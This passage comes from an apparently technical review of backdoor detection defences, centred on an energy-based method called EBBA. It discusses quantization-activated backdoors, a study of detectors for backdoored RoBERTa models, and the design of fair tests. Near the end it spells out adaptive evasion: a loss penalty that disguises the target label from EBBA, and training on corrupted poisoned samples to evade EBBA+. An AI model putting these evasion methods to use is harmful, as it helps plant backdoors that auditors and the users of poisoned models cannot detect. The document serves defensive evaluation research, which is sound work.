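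EBBA uses no gradients, so this problem shouldn't affect it. Logits that preserve accuracy this well probably also preserve the ranking of label energies. This remains a prediction, because Pandey and Ye didn't include an energy-based method. Earlier evidence suggests that quantization can affect detectors that read logits. In *Quantization Backdoors to Deep Learning Commercial Frameworks* (2021), the detectors ABS and MNTD failed on quantized models, and MNTD was sensitive to how the tester obtained the logits.

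Pandey and Ye recommend checking a model before quantization, but this could miss a conditional backdoor that quantization activates. *Qu-ANTI-zation* (2021) describes CIFAR-10 backdoors that worked 9–29% of the time at full precision and 96–100% of the time after 4-bit quantization. Quantization can also disable a backdoor. In *TrojanMaxxing* (2026), which tested models that process both images and text, one backdoor still worked every time at both 8 and 4 bits, while another worked 96% of the time at 4 bits but never at 8 bits.

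### Language-model detectors under unusual training

In *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models* (2024, presented at the EMNLP conference in 2025), Yan, Mo and colleagues varied how intensively a language model learned its backdoor. They trained the model, RoBERTa, to classify film reviews as positive or negative and to recognise hate speech. The trigger was a rare word, a sentence or an unusual grammatical structure.

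Moderate training used 3% poisoning and stopped once the attack worked 70% of the time. Aggressive training also used 3% poisoning, but with a learning rate five times as high, and continued for 200 passes through the data. Conservative training used 0.5% poisoning and half the moderate learning rate, and stopped at the same 70% success rate. Clean accuracy was between 91% and 95% in every case.

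The three detectors were PICCOLO and DBS, which both reconstruct a trigger, and a classifier that Yan and colleagues trained on statistics of other models' weights. On an established benchmark, they had detected 81%, 69% and 69% of backdoored models. In the new tests, aggressive and conservative training each made backdoors harder to detect in 12 of 18 combinations of dataset, trigger and detector. In the most extreme case, the classifier's accuracy on hate-speech models fell from 100% to 0%.

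Conservative training left the backdoor barely strong enough. In one case, the loss at the true trigger was about 5.0, compared with 0.6 after moderate training, so a detector that found the trigger might still have rejected it. Aggressive training made the model respond to the exact trigger but not to similar ones, so the search had almost no gradient to follow. It also changed the weights so much that the models no longer resembled the examples used to train the weight-based detector.

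These tests didn't include an energy-based method either. EBBA's usual outlier test couldn't have worked on these tasks because each has only two classes. Because conservative training uses less poison, it is the more obvious threat to the outlier test on tasks with more classes.

### What a fair test of an energy-based defence would include

The attacks used to test these defences should vary what energy scores depend on. Full-target attacks already defeat EBBA, so the useful range is one target label to about half the classes. At each number of targets, poisoning rates could run from 0.1% to 10%, with conservative, moderate and aggressive training. The test should also include clean-label attacks, source-specific attacks and backdoors that an attacker inserts by editing the weights. For EBBA+, it should include large patches, patterns spread over the whole image and triggers computed for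 each image, because corruption affects these differently.

Clean models are just as important in testing, and some should be trained on unequal classes. One class could be 10% larger than the others in one group of clean models, twice as large in a second and ten times as large in a third. Detection and false positive rates should be reported separately for each group, since an average over mostly balanced models would hide poor results on the unbalanced ones.

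The number of clean models limits what a test can establish. If a detector raises no false alarms on $n$ independent clean models, the 95% upper limit on its false positive rate is

$$1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

If a defence raises no false alarms on 10 clean models, the 95% upper confidence bound on its false-alarm rate is still 26%. With 59 models, the bound is 5%. Showing at the same confidence level that the rate is below 2% takes at least 149 clean models with no false alarms.

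Researchers should choose the threshold on one group of tasks and keep it fixed when testing on the others. Suppose clean traffic-sign models have anomaly indices up to 2 and backdoored ones start at 3, while clean face models range from 4 to 5 and backdoored ones start at 6. AUROC is 1 for each task, but no single threshold separates clean from backdoored models on both. A threshold of 2.5 flags every clean face model, and one of 5.5 misses any backdoored sign model that scores between 3 and 5.5. Researchers should choose the unrelated images and, for EBBA+, the type and strength of corruption in the same way.

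Finally, the attacker should know the defence. An attacker who controls training could add a penalty that hides the target label $t$ from EBBA:

$$L = L_{\text{class}} + \lambda\left(\bar{E}_t - \frac{1}{M-1}\sum_{j \neq t} \bar{E}_j\right)^2$$

Here $L_{\text{class}}$ is the ordinary loss on clean and poisoned samples, $M$ is the number of classes, and the mean energies $\bar{E}$ come from unrelated images that the attacker collects. In the invented five-sign model, "speed limit 80" had a mean energy of −4.00 and the others averaged −2.00, so the penalty starts at $4\lambda$ and falls to zero when the gap closes. Yan and colleagues cite earlier attacks that also keep a backdoored model's logits close to those of a clean one. The defender should test with images the attacker didn't use, to find out whether the disguise works on those too.

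An attacker could try to evade EBBA+ by blurring, compressing and adding noise to some poisoned training samples while keeping the target label on them. This would teach the model to respond to damaged triggers as well as intact ones. A test of this attack should measure how often it fails and how often EBBA+ restores the true label, and compare both rates with those for the same attack without the corrupted training samples.
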